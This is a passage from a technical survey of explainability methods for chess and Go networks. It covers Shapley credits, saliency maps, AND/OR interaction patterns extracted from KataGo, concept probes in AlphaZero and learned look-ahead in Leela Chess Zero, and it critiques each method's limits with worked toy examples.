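| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

The last row conflicts with the paper's text, which describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map. If the row is correct, it suggests that a poor map is worse than none. The gain from SARFA is hard to interpret as learning, because the researchers computed each map from the engine's chosen move, which gave the player a hint about the solution. They did not report whether the same players later did better on new puzzles without maps.

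### Boards the network never saw

All these methods depend on masked boards, many of which look nothing like positions from a real game. For a Go position with 120 stones, the Shapley average includes boards where White has 50 stones and Black has 3. Training a value network on games between equal players does little to make it accurate on such boards.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) demonstrates the problem on artificial data with a known right answer. The model detected outliers, and exactly five features made the example an outlier. Shapley values computed from unrealistic inputs often failed to rank those five highest, because splicing features together created new outliers. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) adds that a model can match the truth perfectly on realistic data and still get very misleading credits because of how it behaves on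 other inputs.

Go networks can be sensitive to small, odd changes. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), researchers added two stones that did not affect the outcome of the game, and KataGo, with 50 simulations, switched its preferred move from E1 to E11. The example shows how a stone could receive credit merely because the network misjudges the board without it, but not how often an ordinary removal misleads the network, since the researchers had searched for stones that would have this effect. Spinnato's credits are probably less prone to this error, because Stockfish can search a strange position before scoring it.

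One reply is that the right way to remove a feature depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes credits that describe what the model uses from credits that reflect how features occur together in real data. The second kind avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can credit a piece that the network does not use if that piece usually appears with one it does use, so it could not settle what AlphaZero values in its advanced h-pawn. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that impossible inputs may matter little to someone who only wants to describe the model's decision boundary.

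*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice still controversial. The reply solves only part of a player's problem. Credits may correctly describe how the network responds to strange boards, but a player needs to know what matters on boards that can occur.

### Stories that nobody can refute

It is easy to read too much into credits, even when they are accurate. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain how trained agents behave. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in a video game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what evidence could refute such a claim.

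They then ran their own tests of some explanations. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it, but it did not do so consistently. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to that display harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same, which shows that similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour.

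These experiments used video games. Chess and Go may be easier because their pieces are distinct objects, but the risk of unsupported explanations is the same. Suppose a white stone in Go gets a high credit and a commentator says this is because it secures the corner. A researcher could test this by adding other stones that make the corner safe anyway. If the first stone's credit hardly changes, the explanation is probably wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps this way, to suggest hypotheses for experiments to test.

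### When the same credits fit different networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model only adds up separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's effect.

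Bilodeau and colleagues study how well someone can tell from the credits alone whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. They measure two rates, the chance of recognising a model whose output would rise and the chance of recognising one whose output would fall. Across all the models that a reasonably flexible network could represent, the worst-case rates cannot add up to more than 1, which flipping a coin already achieves with 0.5 for each. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the example, then adjusts their behaviour far from it until both have the same credits.

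The researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, one of them about chess outcomes. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests, so the problem also occurs outside specially constructed models.

The theorem does not apply directly to removing pieces. It assumes that a feature can vary over a range of values, whereas a stone is either there or not. However, three small boards are enough to show the same ambiguity:

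| Stones present | Toy board | Independent stones | Stone 3 redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On every one of these boards, the Shapley credits are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Yet if White loses stone 3, White's estimate falls by 1.2 points on the toy board, by 0.4 when the stones are independent, and not at all when stone 3 is redundant. A player therefore cannot use the credit to decide whether to defend stone 3. Removing the stone and evaluating the board again would give the loss directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of defining the question first and then querying the model for the answer.

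### What a player can learn from the credits

A player can use a list of credits to decide which pieces to examine. A white pawn with a credit in Black's favour deserves attention, as does a rook with a much smaller credit than its counterpart. If two engines give different estimates for a position, the credits can help to show which pieces account for the difference.

But the list leaves out some of what makes a pattern work. Puri and colleagues point out that removal methods give no credit to empty squares. Yet open files matter in chess, and the empty triangle in Go is partly defined by an empty point. Kings get no credit either. Spinnato's method cannot give the king any importance, even in a position he shows from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov where the best move is a king move. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*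 gets around this by moving the king to another square instead of removing it.

The larger difficulty is that the player has to supply the reason for each number. The credits of 0.32 and 0.56 for the two rooks don't show which pawns restrict the black one. A chess player sees those pawns at once because they have already learned about trapped rooks, but they have no such knowledge of a pattern that nobody has taught. Someone who saw only the credits for the toy board would probably conclude that stone 3 is the least important of three useful stones. The condition worth learning is that all three must be present, which can be seen in the scores of the eight masked boards but not in their averages.

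## Shape patterns extracted from a Go value network

Zhou and colleagues extract shape patterns from KataGo's value network by attributing its output to sets of stones instead of single stones. They first calculate how much each set adds beyond what its smaller parts contribute. Then they rewrite the result so that it depends on as few sets as possible, and look for combinations of stones that recur.

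### Effects that belong to a set

The calculation starts from the advantage scores of masked boards. Write v(T) for the score when the stones in T stay on the board and the others come off. The AND interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. The formula, which the game theorist John Harsanyi published in 1963, takes the score of S, subtracts the scores of the subsets with one stone fewer, adds back those with two fewer, and so on. The result is the part of the score that no smaller set accounts for.

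On the three-stone toy board, stones 1 and 2 score 0.3 together, 0.2 and 0.1 separately, and the empty board scores 0. Their interaction is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0, so the pair adds nothing beyond the two separate effects. For all three stones the sum is

1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 1.2

The only other nonzero interactions are those of the single stones, I({1}) = 0.2 and I({2}) = 0.1. The score of a masked board is the sum of the AND interactions whose stones are all still present. Without White's stone 3, the 1.2 drops out and the score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

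Two other boards had the same Shapley credits as this one, although losing stone 3 had a different cost on each. Their interactions differ:

| Set | Toy board | Independent stones | Stone 3 redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {2} | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {3} | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the last column, stone 3 is worth 0.6 by itself, but when stones 1 and 2 are also present, the interaction of all three stones cancels the 0.6. The Shapley value doesn't show this cancellation because, as Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) prove in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, it divides each interaction equally among its stones.

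### When any one of several stones is enough

Some simple rules can take many AND interactions to express. Suppose a white group lives if White has a stone on either of two points, and its life is worth 1 point of advantage score. Each stone has an effect of 1, and the pair needs an interaction of −1 to avoid counting the group's life twice. If any one of ten stones were enough, the same rule would take 1,023 AND interactions.

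Zhou and colleagues therefore add OR interactions, which count as soon as at least one stone in the set is present. Another paper from the same year, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), sets out the general idea of mixing the two kinds. The OR interaction of S is

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(N∖T)

where N∖T is the board without the stones in T, and v_or is the part of the score that the method assigns to OR interactions. If that part is the whole score, the two-point example gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, so a single interaction replaces three.

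The network returns only one score per board, so the method has to decide how much of it to explain in each way. It splits every score into two parts:

v_and(T) = ½ v(T) + p_T

v_or(T) = ½ v(T) − p_T

The parts add up to v(T) whatever p_T is. A fitting procedure adjusts p_T for every masked board to make the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute values of all interactions, as small as it can. In the two-point example, the AND description has a loss of 3 and the OR description a loss of 1, so the procedure favors the OR description. Zhou and colleagues justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

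Calculating an interaction among many stones also magnifies small errors in the network's output. An interaction of ten stones adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If the errors in those scores are independent, the typical error in the interaction is 32 (the square root of 1,024) times as large as the error in one score. An error of 0.1 would become 3.2, more than the difference between an even game and a 95% chance of winning.

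The procedure may therefore change each score by a small amount q_T, up to ±0.38. Around an even position, a change of 0.38 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 59%. Zhou and colleagues set this limit at 1% of the average size of the strongest 1% of interactions before any fitting, so those interactions must have averaged about 38 points. By comparison, a win probability of 99.9% corresponds to an advantage score of only 6.9. Raw interactions that large can add up to ordinary scores only because they largely cancel one another, so no player could learn much from them one at a time.

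### How lopsided boards produce large patterns

The network learned from games in which both sides had about the same number of stones, but many masked boards are lopsided. Zhou and colleagues grouped the masked boards by imbalance (white stones minus black stones) and averaged the scores in each group. The averages levelled off when one colour had many more stones, which the researchers call saturation. If every extra stone had the same effect, the averages would lie on a straight line.

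Suppose, for example, that wherever White's stones stand, the first two add 1 point each and any more add nothing because White is already winning comfortably.

| White stones | Score | Interaction of all these stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 |

The interactions grow with the number of stones even though the board contains no shape pattern. Someone who saw only the −3 might look for a special five-stone shape.

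The preprint's proof that saturation has this effect does not work as written. It approximates the curve of average scores by a quadratic and depends on the squared terms not cancelling, but they do cancel in any interaction of three or more stones. For three stones, the squares give 9 − 3×4 + 3×1 − 0 = 0. Curves that bend more abruptly, like the one in the example, can produce large interactions, so the diagnosis may still be right.

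To correct for saturation, the researchers subtract a baseline a_k from the score of every masked board with imbalance k:

u(T) = v(T) − a_k

Each a_k starts as the average score at that imbalance, and the fitting procedure then adjusts it together with p and q to reduce the L1 loss. In the made-up example, the baseline would correctly remove every interaction. On real boards, the interactions describe the corrected score u, so a reader has to add a_k back to get the network's score. A white stone whose interactions are all zero may still be worth as much as an average extra stone, so zero doesn't mean the stone is useless.

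An optional penalty also increases the loss by five times the magnitude of every interaction among six to ten stones. On average, interactions among many stones were much weaker with the researchers' revised method than with the original one.

They want small sets because a pattern of eight stones probably appears in only one game, while a pattern of three may appear in others. Experiments on image classifiers support this. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) trained two classifiers on separate halves of a data set. More than 70% of the effect of single image patches in one classifier also appeared in the other, compared with 33% for sets of six patches. However, a penalty on large sets changes only the explanation, not the network. If KataGo's network does respond to an eight-stone shape, the penalty makes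 the procedure favor describing that response through smaller sets.

### Ten stones at a time

Zhou and colleagues generated positions by having KataGo play against itself on a full 19×19 board. In each position they chose five white and five black stones to mask in every possible combination, and left the others in place as a fixed background. They limited the selection to ten stones because ten give 1,024 masked boards, while forty would give more than a trillion.

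With the original method, 80–85% of the interactions had a negligible effect. With the correction for saturation, more than 90% were weak across 50 positions. The researchers kept the interactions that were more than 15% as strong as the strongest one for further analysis. This still left about 100 to 250 per position, which they considered too many to teach.

The number of strong interactions is also high for the amount of data. The method can use up to 2,046 interactions (1,023 of each kind) to explain 1,024 scores, and there is one strong interaction for every four to ten scores.

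The preprint reports that the interactions closely reproduce the network's scores on all the masked boards. But its formula adds up every interaction, including the weak ones. With the baselines restored, such a sum must match the network except for the small changes q, so the result doesn't show that the strong interactions are enough. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test on models for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. They kept only the 100 strongest interactions and still reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The same test on KataGo would show whether a few strong interactions are enough there too.

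The fixed background is a more serious limitation for players. The method never removes a background stone, so no interaction can include one. If a capture depends on a distant ladder stone in the background, the method will attribute the capture to the nearby stones alone.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhou and colleagues emphasise mathematical rigour. Their central theorem states that the interactions add up to the network's score on every masked board. This would be true of any function, so it provides no evidence that the network contains shape patterns. If we chose the scores of the eight toy boards by rolling dice, the interactions from Harsanyi's formula would still reproduce those scores exactly.

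The sparsity of the interactions, meaning that only a few are strong, is evidence about the network because random scores would not usually produce it. But the method also searches for a sparse description, so some of the sparsity comes from the fitting. Shuffling the 1,024 scores among the masked boards and rerunning the procedure could show how much. If over 90% of the interactions were still weak, that figure would be little evidence about the network. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a control.

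There is also a theoretical argument for expecting sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derive it for networks that meet three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some maximum number of inputs.
- On average, the network's output never falls as more of the input becomes visible.
- On average, the output does not drop too steeply when part of the input is hidden. With m′ of m inputs left, it must keep at least the fraction (m′/m)^p of its value, for some constant p.

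If positive and negative effects do not largely cancel, the number of strong interactions of a given size then grows at most roughly like n^(p+δ), where n is the number of inputs and δ is a correction term. The number of possible sets, 2^n, grows much faster. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. With ten words per sentence, the models had about 29 to 51 strong interactions on average out of 1,024 possible, while the theoretical limits averaged 184 to 293. About 85–90% of the sentences met the second condition. The rest had more strong interactions, but still fewer than 80 on average.

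These conditions suit Go less well than they suit a network that recognises dogs, where seeing more of the picture normally makes the answer clearer. If the ten chosen stones leave the balance of the game unchanged, the average score is the same before any of them are put back on the board and after all of them are, so it can satisfy the second condition only by staying constant throughout. The first condition is doubtful too, because surrounding a large group may take a dozen stones, and removing any one of them may let the group escape.

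Ren and colleagues list cases where interactions are not sparse, including outputs with random noise, outputs that depend on whether the number of inputs is odd or even, and OR relationships among many inputs (if a method allows only AND interactions). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check strictly whether a Go network meets the theorem's conditions, so they measured sparsity directly. Their case for KataGo therefore depends more on those measurements than on the theorem.

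Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the three conditions with two. The average output must rise as more inputs become visible, and its rate of increase must change smoothly. The first condition raises the same difficulty for an even Go position.

### From interactions to shapes

To reduce hundreds of interactions to something teachable, Zhou and colleagues look for coalitions, sets of stones that recur inside several interactions. If the strong interactions include {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}, then {1, 3, 8} is a coalition, and the researchers treat it as one shape pattern. They measure its contribution as

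φ(T) = Σ over S ⊇ T of (|T| / |S|) × [I_and(S) + I_or(S)]

Every interaction that contains the whole coalition adds a share of its value to the coalition's φ, equal to the fraction of the interaction's stones that are in the coalition. A positive φ favours White and a negative one favours Black. On the toy board, the only nonzero interaction that contains both stones 1 and 2 is the one among all three stones, which has a value of 1.2. The coalition {1, 2} has two of those three stones, so φ({1, 2}) = ⅔ × 1.2 = 0.8.

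The Shapley credits of the two stones add up to 1.1. φ is 0.3 lower because it leaves out their separate effects, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula for this difference in the preprint's main text has the wrong sign, giving +0.3 instead of −0.3. The preprint's appendix and Zheng and colleagues, who devised φ, give the correct relation.

φ does not measure the value of having the shape on the board, though a player might read it that way. On the toy board, φ is 0.8, but placing stones 1 and 2 on the empty board raises the score by 0.3, and removing them from the full board lowers it by 1.5.

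φ can even fall when a useful stone joins the coalition. On the board with independent stones, stone 1 alone has a φ of 0.6. If the description uses only AND interactions, none of them contains both stone 1 and stone 2, so φ({1, 2}) is 0. Including stone 2 has lowered φ by 0.6, although stone 2 adds 0.5 to White's score on every board where it appears.

Zheng and colleagues propose measures that can flag this. One of them, Q, is the proportion of the stones' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole coalition. For stones 1 and 2, Q is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73 on the toy board and 0 on the board with independent stones. In their tests on networks trained to reproduce functions with known interactions, Q averaged 0.95 for groups of inputs that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. Reporting Q next to φ would let a player see whether a set of stones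 works as a unit.

A coalition recurs across several interactions in one position, whereas players need shapes that recur across several games. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how three interactions of three stones carry over to a second board, but they do not measure how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues measured this in photographs of faces with glasses, and found that a list of 100 common interactions covered 83% of the strong interactions in an average photograph. Each face had the same nine labelled parts, such as the nose and the left eye. Go stones have no such labels, and the same shape can appear in another corner, rotated or mirrored, so a similar test would first need a rule for deciding when two shapes match.

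### Different explanations of the same network

The same scores can be split into AND and OR interactions in more than one way. Suppose two white stones each add 1 point independently. The procedure can describe them with a separate effect of 1 for each stone, or with an AND interaction of 1 and an OR interaction of 1 for the pair. In the second description, only the OR interaction counts when one stone is present, so the score is 1. Both interactions count when both stones are present, so the score is 2.

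Both descriptions match the network on every board and have an L1 loss of 2, the lowest of any description. Yet φ for the pair is 0 in one and 2 in the other, so a player would learn from the first that the stones are unrelated and from the second that they form a powerful shape.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, found the same kind of ambiguity in a real network. They took a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative and ran the fitting procedure twice on the same sentence, with different starting values for the split. When they compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run, only 21% overlapped.

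The L1 loss is convex, so the procedure could not get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. The two runs must therefore have either reached different solutions with equal loss or stopped on a nearly flat stretch before reaching the minimum. In either case, seeking the sparsest description was not enough to identify a single explanation.

This criticism comes from the same laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University as the Go preprint. Chen and colleagues conclude that the existing method does not yet give faithful patterns. They propose extracting interactions from several networks trained for the same task and favouring those that all the networks share. Researchers could try this on Go, since the KataGo project has published many trained networks. A shared interaction would be less likely to result from chance in one training run or one fit, though the networks could still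 all misjudge the same positions.

The group still uses the basic method. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) splits each output into two adjustable halves and minimises the same kind of loss. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes that slight noise in the output may significantly affect the interactions, especially the large ones.

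Zhang and colleagues defend the approach by showing that pairs of language models shared a large part of their interactions, especially those of one or two words. They also accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their account is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. This is a more modest claim than the Go preprint makes.

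### What the professionals made of the shapes

Zhou and colleagues marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional Go players, who co-wrote the preprint. They show sixteen of these from four positions and report, without giving counts, that many cases fitted human understanding and a few conflicted with it. Because people chose the coalitions, the list may omit shapes that a professional would not have thought of.

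Most of the cases that matched the players' judgment involve a wasted stone. In one position, φ was lower for {1, 2, 3, 8} than for {2, 3, 8}, and lower for {1, 2, 3, 7} than for {2, 3, 7}. The researchers inferred that white stone 1 was a low-value move, and the players agreed that stones 1, 2 and 3 had little effect together. In another position, {1, 3, 8} and {2, 3, 8} each had a higher φ than {1, 2, 3, 8}. The players judged that stone 2 was a wasted move once stones 1, 3 and 8 were in place.

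The players may be right about these stones, but the inference from φ is unreliable. On the board with independent stones, φ also fell when stone 2 joined stone 1, even though stone 2 was not wasted at all. As with the Shapley credits, removing the stone would test this more directly.

In another case, the coalition {1, 5, 8} had a higher φ than {1, 2, 8}. The players explained that stone 5 protects four white stones, while stone 2 does much less. Because the coalitions are the same size, this comparison avoids the problem of adding a stone, but it still counts only the interactions that include stones 1 and 8.

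The puzzling cases are potentially more interesting, since new knowledge would have to come from somewhere like these:

| Position | Coalition | φ | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3 | {6, 7, 8} | 1.00 | White |
| Game 3 | {3, 6, 7} | −1.15 | Black |
| Game 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1.34 | White |
| Game 4 | {1, 2, 3, 9} | −1.71 | Black |

In each game, the two coalitions differ by one stone and have opposite signs. The professionals could not explain the Game 3 result. The preprint lists the Game 4 result as another conflict with human understanding. Its appendix gives more such cases, including a black stone that appeared, based on φ, to be a low-value move, though the players thought it was valuable.

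Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as a source of new insights into Go. They could be, but a conflict could also come from an error in the value network. The method could also produce one through a tie between AND and OR descriptions, a fitted baseline or the choice of background stones.

Researchers could repeat the extraction from other starting values and with other background stones, and discard any coalition whose φ changed sign. They could then run a long search on positions with and without each remaining shape to check the network's evaluation. A coalition that passed both tests would be worth a professional's study even if nobody could explain it yet. The preprint reports neither test, and Zhou and colleagues had not posted a revised version by January 2026.

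Zheng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, applied φ to KataGo again. They let the program play 40 moves against itself, and professionals picked ten stones to analyse. This time the candidate shapes came from two sources. Professionals marked classical shapes, and the researchers also took the strongest interactions directly from the network, so a shape could make the list without looking sensible to anyone. (Their formula adds the imbalance baseline instead of subtracting it. Taken literally this would double the saturation, so it is probably a misprint.)

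The researchers write that these results help expert players learn shape patterns. Neither paper reports teaching the shapes to anyone or testing whether a player could use them in a new game.

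## Looking for known human concepts inside the network

Zhou and colleagues calculated their shape patterns only from the boards they gave the value network and the scores it returned. Other researchers examine the numbers the network computes between the board and the score to see whether ideas players already have, such as king safety, appear there. If so, an explanation could use a player's own vocabulary and still describe the network's computation.

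### Reading a concept from the activations

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines an AlphaZero network with 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 activations for every square of the chessboard, or 16,384 in total.

A probe is a simple model that tries to read a concept from these numbers. The researcher first defines the concept as a rule that gives every position a value, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. After running many positions through the network and recording the activations z at one layer, the researcher looks for weights w and a constant b that bring

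w · z + b

as close as possible to the concept's value. The network itself stays fixed. The weights w form a concept vector, a direction in the activations along which the probe's output rises fastest.

Suppose a layer had only three activations and the probe's weights were (0, 2, −1), with b = 0. A position with activations (5, 1, 0) would score 2, and one with (5, 0, 1) would score −1. The first activation is large in both positions but has no effect on the score.

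This method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which may be false. A network might instead represent a concept by switching on exactly one of two activations, so that the concept is absent when both are on or both are off. A weighted sum of the two activations can classify at most three of these four cases correctly, so a poor score doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

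A more flexible probe could read such a code, but it might also compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. Every concept that McGrath and colleagues studied is a function of the board, so the network's input already contains the information. They compare the input to a picture with scrambled pixels, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A probe measures how easily a simple formula can extract a concept at a given layer.

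### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues' 2022 study in PNAS was an early test of whether a program trained without human games would develop human concepts. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, including material, mobility, threats, king safety and the total score. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each concept, they fitted probes to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes on new positions.

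They did this at every layer and for many versions of the network saved during a million-step training run, then plotted accuracy as a surface over layer and training step. For numerical concepts, the height is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

Many of the surfaces began to rise at around 32,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, r² for Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. A second training run gave similar results.

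Probe accuracy for threats, material and imbalance (a Stockfish term that scores combinations of pieces) peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these quantities in further calculations and then discard them, or may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, were hard to read at every layer.

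The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value v directly from six of the Stockfish concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The advantage score equals twice the expression inside the brackets, so the model is an ordinary sum when expressed as an advantage score. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps. When the researchers used only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the conventional values of the pieces after 128,000 steps.

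Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also read games between saved versions of the program. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better. He attributed the next two improvements, at 64,000 and 128,000 steps, largely to better evaluation of king safety and of which attacks would work. His account matches the order in the regression, which is useful support because he worked from the games alone, without seeing these measurements.

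Kramnik also thought that tactical skill developed before positional skill. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The version from 64,000 training steps outperformed the one from 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The next version gained a further 152 and 123 points, respectively. McGrath and colleagues call these small differences between sharp and quiet openings circumstantial evidence.

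The program's opening preferences depended partly on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs produced a strong preference for the Berlin Defence, while the other two favoured the traditional pawn move to a6. The two defences are about equally good, so one network's preference is little evidence that either is better.

### Present, used, or responsible

Suppose a value network gives White a win probability of 0.73, and a probe of layer 8 gives a high score for White's king safety. The conclusion that White is better because its king is safe combines three claims that need different evidence.

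| Claim | Experiment | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| King safety can be read from the activations | Test a probe on new positions | Probe the raw board, an untrained network and random targets |
| The network uses it | Change the activations that seem to encode it and watch the output | Make equally large changes in random directions |
| It accounts for this 0.73 | Make the change in this position and measure how much the estimate moves | Do the same for competing explanations |

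A network could use king safety to choose moves without using it for the value estimate. It could also use king safety for most estimates, while its estimate of 0.73 in this position comes from an extra rook.

McGrath and colleagues' probes provide evidence only for the first claim. The researchers compared their results with probes on the raw board, to measure what the network's computation adds, and with probes for random numbers, to check whether a probe could fit arbitrary targets. Neither control rules out that a probe detects some other quantity that rises and falls with king safety in human games. The regression on AlphaZero's value has the same weakness. It also does not use the activations, and it describes an average over many positions instead of the reason for one estimate.

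Researchers usually rule out a confounder by changing only the concept, but this is hard in chess. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can change the activations instead, as McGrath and colleagues point out, but this may create combinations of activations that no real position would produce, much as removing pieces can.

A probe's result also depends on the positions used to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found with image classifiers that different probe datasets can lead to different conclusions about the same network. In chess, passed pawns are more common in endgames, so a probe fitted to whole games might partly detect that few pieces remain. A probe fitted only to endgames could rely less on that clue. Both probes would produce a direction labelled "passed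 pawn", but the two directions might have little in common.

### Hex, Go, Stockfish and Chess960

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) looks for human concepts in AlphaZero trained on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One such concept is the bridge, two stones that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them. Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the final layers, and long-term ones in the middle layers.

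Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used players' written comments on about 10,000 Go games. Their probes used a network's activations to predict whether a comment would mention terms such as "ko" or "atari", and worked best in later layers. This avoids writing a rule for each concept, but comments reflect what players thought worth mentioning as well as what was on the board. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's neural network and compared its evaluations with those of the older handcrafted function to explain where the two differed.

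Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes still work when memorised openings don't help. Their network was a transformer that plays chess without search. They collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back-rank pieces, and had strong players label them with six concepts, 40 positions for each.

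Probes fitted to standard chess did worse on Chess960 in every comparison. The researchers describe the drop as 10–20%, but their table shows losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes picked up features specific to standard positions.

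Accuracy also fell with depth, from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues call the later representations "alien", but McGrath and colleagues explain a similar drop by suggesting that the information may have served its purpose or changed form, and that would also fit here. The probes' own performance is another reason for caution. One type used all the activations in a layer and identified knight outposts only 62% of the time, while a simpler probe that used a small part of them reached 84%. The first probe had all the information available to the second, so its lower score must come from how it was built or fitted.

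### Future moves inside Leela

The mate-threat probes suggested that AlphaZero's network computes some consequences of moves before any search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found much stronger evidence of this in Leela Chess Zero. They studied its policy network without search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate.

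Leela's network is a transformer with separate activations for each square, so the researchers could check whether h4 mattered before any piece had moved there. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they used activation patching, copying the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original board.

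In layer 10, patching the square where White's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Cutting this single connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the future move can be read from the network, and the patching and cutting show that Leela uses it in these puzzles.

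*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the player's third move and, more weakly, the fourth. It also found that Leela considers alternative lines: disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose another. Probes could read the opponent's replies as well, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that Leela's choice depended on them directly. The network may therefore represent the replies without using them as a player would expect.

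These results limit what a static pattern can explain. An explanation of the knight sacrifice has to include the moves, because the sacrifice works by forcing the pawn to capture, after which the rook can reach h4. The arrangement of pieces might be enough to predict that the sacrifice works, since the continuation depends only on the current position. But a player who knew only the arrangement might try it in a game where another piece could block the rook.

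Jenner and colleagues measured Leela's choice of move, not its value estimate. Leela computes both from the same layers, so look-ahead could well affect the estimate, but their experiments don't show how much. They also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and in quiet positions static patterns may explain more of what the network computes.

### A correct calculation can be overruled

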